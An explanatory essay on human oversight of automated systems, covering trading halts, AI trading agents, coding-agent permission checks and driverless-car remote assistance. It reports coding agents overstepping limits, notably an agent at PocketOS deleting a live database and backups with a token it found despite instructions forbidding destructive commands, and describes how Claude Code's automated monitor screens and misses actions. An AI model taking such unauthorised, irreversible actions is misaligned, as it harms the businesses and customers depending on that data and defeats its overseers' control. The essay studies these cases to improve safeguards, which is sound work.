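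In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system detected that further sales were likely to set off a cascade and automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and interest in buying had grown. The price steadied and then began to recover.

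A pause like this gives people a chance to intervene in trading that is otherwise too fast for them. In five seconds, a trader already at a screen might cancel an order or place a new one, but could hardly work out why the market was falling. Much of the new buying may have come from programs, and the price might have recovered without a pause. A pause of five or 15 minutes gives people a more realistic chance to check the news, telephone a client or find a faulty program.

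The five-second pause covered only the futures, and many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms' programs had stopped automatically so that staff could assess the risk, which was sensible for each firm but left few buyers in the market. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. A limit that protects one firm can therefore harm others, which is a good reason to pause a stock on every exchange at once.

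### Whether halts speed up selling

Critics of trading halts argue that traders who expect one will hurry to sell before they are locked in, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the possibility of a market-wide halt makes prices more volatile as the threshold gets closer and raises the chance of reaching it.

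China provides the best-known real case. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5%, and closing the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, when it reached the 7% limit within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that night. Chinese shares had also fallen sharply in 2015 without these halts, so some of the selling would probably have happened anyway.

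The American experience with trading halts in March 2020 was better. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time, but it did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later judged that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges were assessing their own rules. Four halts are also a small sample, and one came a second after the market opened, too soon for traders to react to an approaching threshold.

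The spacing between halt thresholds may partly explain the difference between the two markets. After the first halt, the Chinese market was only two percentage points from closing for the day, while the American market was six points from a second halt, which would last only 15 minutes. The evidence supports setting thresholds far apart, but it is too thin to justify abandoning halts.

### AI agents that trade for customers

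All these limits predate services that let ordinary investors give an AI agent access to their accounts. The US broker Robinhood (2026) launched such a service on 27 May, with spending controls and a way to disable an agent instantly. On its help page *Trading with your agent*, Robinhood tells customers that an agent can trade without confirmation if they have asked it to. It also warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time and that customers bear all the risk. The comparison site Finder reports that agents built in Robinhood's app ask for approval by default.

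Other companies restrict AI agents differently. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets agents trade and make payments within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), the broker Charles Schwab describes a small trial in which the AI model cannot move clients' funds.

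US regulators have so far issued guidance on AI trading agents but no rule that requires a person to approve their trades. *GenAI*, published in December 2025 by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, suggests that firms consider where to have a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. In January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by the FINRA executive Ruppert, described agents that trade under "varying levels of human oversight" and stated that it created no new requirements. The SEC and FINRA still hold firms to the same obligations whatever technology they use, as *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, explains.

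SEC chairman Paul Atkins seems to prefer to wait before regulating. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) praised the agency for letting electronic trading develop in the 1990s before writing rules to fit it. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats in Congress sent Atkins 13 questions, including whether the SEC requires order limits or trade approvals for agents and who is liable for their mistakes. They asked for answers by 31 July. In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the blog elmerdata.ai (2026) had found no public reply by 13 August.

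In October, the CFTC was still considering whether and how its rules apply to trades by autonomous agents (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). Hong Kong's regulator plans guidance that would keep people accountable throughout the process (Srinivasan, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, 2026).

Rule 15c3-5 still covers brokers that send an agent's orders to an exchange, but it was written to limit financial and regulatory risk, and a mistake in a small customer's account may not count as either. If someone asks an agent to sell half of a $5,000 holding and it sells everything, the order would pass every check because it is small, the price is fair and the customer owns the shares. As at Knight, each control can work correctly without checking whether anyone wanted the trade.

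Foster and Sherman also worry that agents trained on similar data could all sell at once, though they give no example of this happening. A broker's limits would be a poor defence, since every order could be within them, so price bands and market-wide halts would have to contain the sell-off.

For most individual investors, requiring their approval for each order is a reasonable default. Someone who trades a few times a month loses almost nothing by taking a minute to read an order, and may have information the agent lacks, such as that the money is for next month's rent. An investor who wants an agent to trade hundreds of times a day cannot usefully check each order, and putting only a small sum in the account protects them better.

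## Coding agents and the approval of commands

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "add a refund button", then edits the software and runs commands to carry it out. An investor who trades a few times a month can read every order, but a software developer using a coding agent may be asked to approve hundreds of commands a day. Most of the evidence on how people supervise these agents concerns Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic.

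### What the tests can measure

Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches the code, changes the calculation and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that compare the software's results with the right answers. One test fails because a $50 order with 10% tax now comes to $50 instead of $55. The agent reads the error message, finds that its change removed the tax, and keeps trying until every test passes, without the developer having to do anything.

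*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four exchanges. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In Morris's terms, people keep most of the why loop, while the agent runs most of the how loop.

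Passing tests are a clear sign of success, but they can't show whether customers want a feature such as a refund button. Anthropic counted passing tests and saved code changes as evidence of a successful session, but acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone later used the code. Other problems build up slowly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 65% had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

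Tests also don't check most of what an agent does while producing the finished code. If it deletes a customer database while fixing the tax calculation, the new calculation may still pass every test. This matters more as agents move beyond writing code to operating software, for example by deploying or monitoring it, because a mistake there can affect a live system immediately. The share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on such work rose from 14% to 21% between October and April.

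### Asking permission for each command

The usual protection has been to have the developer approve the agent's actions. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. They could have reviewed each request carefully and still approved this many, since most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

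The ways users avoided permission requests are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

Some approval requests are hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. These reports cannot show how often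 review fails, because nobody files a report when a user stops a bad command.

### The planted command

Anthropic directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

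Testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

These testers were busy throughout, unlike the people in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, so being busy evidently doesn't keep people attentive when nearly every request is harmless. Programmers share this problem with doctors, who also miss errors when they check an AI's diagnosis.

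The review formula gives a rough estimate of what these catch rates are worth. The table uses the earlier invented figures: one command in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful command costs $10,000, and each human review costs $1.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Average loss avoided per command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| Tester, whole study | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Tester, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.50 |
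| Automated check | 89% | $8.90 |

A review early in the session is worth 70 cents more than it costs, while one after 50 requests loses 50 cents. On these figures, a company would do better to stop asking the developer to approve commands partway through the session.

Adding a person to the automated check helps very little. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. With the same invented figures, the extra review would cost $1 per command and avoid about 6 cents of loss, so it would break even only if a harmful command cost about $175,000. Losing a company's live database could easily cost that much, so it can make sense for a person to review a few commands that risk such a loss and leave the rest to the check.

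### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing code inside the project need no check, partly because developers can review and reverse those edits later. For riskier actions, a second AI model compares the command with the user's messages and a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as mass deletion. This second model is not given the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it.

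The model first makes a quick, deliberately cautious judgment, then looks more carefully at anything it flagged. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick pass wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. After a block, the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

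At the $50 per false alarm used earlier, wrongly blocking 0.4% of actions would cost an average of 20 cents an action, far less than the $8.90 of avoided loss. Most wrong blocks would cost much less than $50, because the agent only has to try again.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in letting it run longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk. Real developers may therefore catch more than 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

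The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often less obvious. An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

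Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was serious enough to damage a live system. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

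Automated checks performed much worse in an independent test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products using deliberately vague requests for 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. When the agents tried to act on something outside the permitted scope, the checks let them do so 54% of the time in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The checks also wrongly blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. In this sample, there was no significant evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

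The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, and it also tried to delete a colleague's files. The check could compare the deletion with the request, but the user had not said whose files the agent could delete.

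Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits. The checks now missed 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Writing down the limits may therefore prevent more harm, in less of a developer's time, than approving commands.

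These results are consistent with the 89%, because deleting the wrong person's old files is harder to recognise than a plainly dangerous command. They also show how much the value of a check depends on the task. If 37% of permitted actions were wrongly blocked and each block cost $50, the false alarms would cost $18.50 per action, more than twice the loss the check avoids in the table. Yang and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether developers would have done better. Developers might know which files belong to a colleague, but that would help only if they read the request.

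Stating the limits does not help if the request is a mistake. A developer might tell an agent to delete a database table that looks unused, without knowing that the accounts department needs it every December. The command matches the request, so a check that compares the two is unlikely to block it. For high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use), Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

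In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still misses 11% of the planted commands. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Most users will probably keep the default setting. By November, that was auto mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

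### Why plans get more attention than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of command requests. A plan for the refund button might list the files to change and propose letting customers return only whole orders. A developer who knows that customers often return one item out of three can see the problem without decoding a command. The developer also has only one plan to read, while carrying it out may take dozens of actions.

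*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that users get the most information when they approve a plan or a proposed file edit, and the least when they approve a single command, which is often shown as one line of code. Most approval requests are for single commands.

The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed mostly intervened over problems that can be visible in an agent's plan. They stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

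Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. All of these figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

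A high rejection rate does not prove that people catch dangerous plans, because many users may have wanted a different design. Anthropic's experiment did not test this either, since it planted the dangerous step in a command rather than a plan. Approving a plan also gives no protection against an action the agent devises partway through, when it meets a problem the plan did not mention.

### Watching instead of approving

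As people gain experience with agents, many move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops, finishes or is interrupted.

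Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but differently. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons suggest that people are good at keeping an agent on course, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can stop a destructive command in time.

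Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a useful form of escalation, but like other forms, it misses cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

In the same study, Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This percentage does not measure how much damage each action could do. It is also a rough estimate, because an AI model classified the actions and could not always distinguish real ones from tests. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it. Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply to law, medicine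 or finance, where checking an agent's work can take much more effort.

### The deletion at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing.

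The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also gave permission to delete data. A single request deleted the volume, including the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

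The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. It had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

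A person on the loop could not have prevented this, because the harm was complete before anyone could understand what was happening. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those instructions, just as nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit.

Narrower access would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent did. The request would have failed with a token that could only manage web addresses. Crane complains that Railway did not offer tokens limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that it had not made clear which kind to choose. A token limited to the staging environment could not have reached the live database.

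With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored recent data the same day, although the deletion would still have happened. Railway kept off-site copies for disasters, but these did not help Crane on Saturday morning.

A confirmation step might also have worked. Crane wants one that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An ordinary permission request from the coding tool would have been a weaker safeguard, since the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A developer could have seen that the command would delete something, but not that the car rental businesses depended on the volume. Railway was better placed to ask, because it could have named the service using the volume.

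Railway chose a delay instead. Its website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour window now applied to both. Customers can now recover their data if they notice the loss within two days, even if nobody caught the bad command before it ran. The change protects all Railway customers, including those unaware of the PocketOS incident.

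In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching closely might have saved some of those files, but few people watch an agent that closely, and not having to is much of the reason for using one.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claiming that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They argue that this damage lasts longer than fatigue, which a break can relieve. Developers who no longer write the code find it harder to judge what the agent proposes, so they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

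They also describe how this could make the agents worse. Companies often use people's approval as a signal when they train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These summaries and plans would be even harder to review properly, so the next round of approvals would be even less reliable.

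The evidence for fatigue is strong and includes the planted-command study. The evidence that people who supervise coding agents suffer a lasting loss of skill is more limited. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, or early studies of people writing essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that followed developers for several years and measured whether they became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, but they do not show that it has happened.

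One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as it works. They propose that companies schedule breaks, have developers regularly work without AI, and group related actions for review together. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. Such tests would show a company what share of the planted errors its own reviewers catch, although managers could misuse the results to judge employees.

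Another remedy, which Morris prefers, is to improve the agent's instructions and tests instead of correcting each output. If an agent keeps mishandling sales tax, for example, a new test can catch the error every time, even after a person would have stopped paying attention. Yang and colleagues' results from stating limits support this approach, as does Railway's change to deletions.

Oversight still depends on skill, because someone has to realise that a test is missing, and a developer who has not read the code for a year may not. Anthropic's June study offers some indirect evidence that such knowledge matters. In sessions that ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices at the task gave up without achieving anything 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a professional programmer, so an accountant may be the best person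 to decide what a tax program's tests should cover.

Morris is therefore right about where developers should spend most of their time, and Mitchell and colleagues are right that companies must protect the knowledge this work needs. Neither position justifies asking a person to approve every command. Agents can edit and test code alone when the changes are easy to reverse, and an automated check can screen most other commands. People should decide what to build, state the limits, and approve the few actions that could do serious damage and can't be undone.

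If coding agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, there may be few enough requests for developers to give each one proper attention. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, and if 0.8% of them are irreversible, a developer would get about one request every three sessions. This estimate combines two different sets of data, and some projects will have many more requests. It also assumes that something reliably recognises irreversible actions, and the agent at PocketOS failed to do so. The company that stores the data can identify a deletion more easily and hold it until the owner confirms.

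## Driverless cars and remote assistance

A car in traffic has to keep making decisions, unlike a system that can hold a deletion until someone confirms it. At 45 mph, a car travels 66 feet every second. A remote assistant can help with its decisions only if the car can drive safely while it waits for an answer.

Companies involve people in automated driving in three ways. With driver supervision, the car steers and brakes while someone in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when necessary. Many driver-assistance systems on sale work this way, as do many tests of driverless cars. With remote assistance, the car drives itself with nobody at the wheel and can send a request for advice to staff elsewhere. With remote driving, someone outside the car steers and brakes it over a mobile network.

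Companies differ in whether remote staff may drive a vehicle or only advise it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows its staff only to advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's staff also mostly advise, but Tesla told Markey that they may drive a stuck car as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can then go no faster than 10 mph.

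### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car can ask a human remote agent which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.

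The agent may answer the question, suggest a lane, or draw a suggested path. The car checks the advice against its sensor data and decides whether and when to follow it. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo's remote agents do not steer or brake. The closest they come is using a tool that moves a stopped car a short distance, at 2 mph, from a fast road onto the shoulder. The company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, told Senator Ed Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. He also wrote that advice takes "a matter of seconds" to arrive, and that the car usually resolves the problem itself before then.

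The delay in getting a remote agent's response is the main reason that braking and steering stay with the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay on the connection at 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those abroad. Sending a picture to an agent abroad and getting a command back therefore takes half a second, during which a car at 45 mph covers 33 feet. If the agent needs five seconds to look and reply, the car covers 330 feet. An instruction to brake for a child would be useless by then, though the answer to "which lane is closed?" would probably still be right.

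Waymo has far too few remote assistance agents to watch every car. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests from a shared queue and do not monitor particular cars.

Most of this is Waymo's own account. The company reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. But Senator Edward J. Markey's office complains in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that none of the seven companies would tell him how often their staff help. McNamara argued that the raw number of requests is not important, partly because cars often request help when they could safely proceed without it, and called the detailed figures a trade secret. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of a driverless car's good record depends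 on people.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and video of the employee. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

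| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other"; does not predict that she will cross | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Detects that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
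| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had detected her in plenty of time, but each time the program changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not tell she was crossing the road. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. To prevent possible radar interference, it had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Uber relied on the employee to catch whatever the system missed.

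The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. To prevent the crash, she had to notice the danger before the system did. An alert as soon as the system detected the emergency would hardly have helped, since the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop and only 1.2 remained.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including an unbroken 26.5 seconds on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, and nothing had gone wrong. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research finding that people get worse at detecting failures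 as failures become rarer, much as Bainbridge had argued about industrial plants.

Uber's management made this worse. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It banned phones and had a camera in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

One crash cannot show how often people fail at this job, though the NTSB also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The changes Uber made after its crash are a useful guide to what supervision needs. It restored the second employee, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. This may have been the most valuable change, because Volvo's simulations suggest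 it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, whether or not anyone was watching.

### Cars that don't know they need help

Remote assistance avoids long, uneventful watching because agents become involved only when a car escalates a case to them. A car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction blocks traffic, whereas a patient can often wait when a program that renews prescriptions escalates a case to a doctor.

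The car must recognise that it needs help before a person can assist. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Koopman describes how a Cruise robotaxi failed to do this after a collision left a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car alerted its operations centre but pulled over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian along. A person who could see the scene would have told it to stay still.

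When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, the car braked by itself and stopped almost immediately, according to NTSB investigators. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. The car handled the braking, which took fractions of a second, and a person handled the steps that could wait. The best default after any collision is probably for the car to stay where it is until someone has checked that it is safe to move.

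### When the person gives the wrong answer

Escalation can also fail when the car correctly requests help. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop signs out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the investigation is still open.

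The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, which was correct, but the agent's answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update after similar incidents with school buses.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, since Waymo also employs agents in the Philippines, and whether a slow connection caused the error. The agent's location makes the lack of a US licence a less likely explanation, and a delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to make someone misread a stationary bus.

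The office has stronger grounds for doubting the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because its software is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

A better safeguard would take account of how much harm each mistake could do. Waiting for a parked bus delays the car by a minute or so, but passing a bus while children are crossing could kill one of them. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or have the car wait until the bus leaves. Either rule would cause little disruption because the situation is uncommon and the car has already stopped.

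### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that this is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a surge in requests and a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

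Other accounts support this. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre that studies technology and law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent's answer to one car may achieve nothing if the car in front is still waiting for its own. Waymo's count of successful crossings is a poor measure of how well remote assistance coped, because it does not show how many requests went unanswered or for how long.

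A small shortage of agents can quickly create long waits. In an invented example, 70 agents each need 20 seconds per request, so together they answer 210 a minute. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, 900 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. A company can't plan its staffing from the average number of requests, because one power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at the same moment. Insulin pumps don't have this problem, because one wearer's meal doesn't affect anyone else's pump.

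Better software could make a surge in requests for help harder to handle. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as they improve, and that it will adjust staffing to match. Fewer agents would then be on duty when something unusual affects the whole fleet.

During the power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then began updating the cars to give them more information about regional outages. The cars should therefore send fewer questions to remote staff in the next power cut, though they may send different ones in an earthquake or a flood. Setting a limit on the queue in advance would give more general protection. If waits exceeded, say, 30 seconds, the company would stop sending out new cars and have those already on the road park where they can.

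### The freeway ban of November 2026

A car that confidently misreads a scene does not request remote assistance. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered lanes of Highway 101, south of San Francisco, that were closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would understand what the officers were doing even if they had never seen it before.

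California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026: *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covered both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless tests, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

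The company then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), which covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. It issued one because the cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix. The DMV's restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

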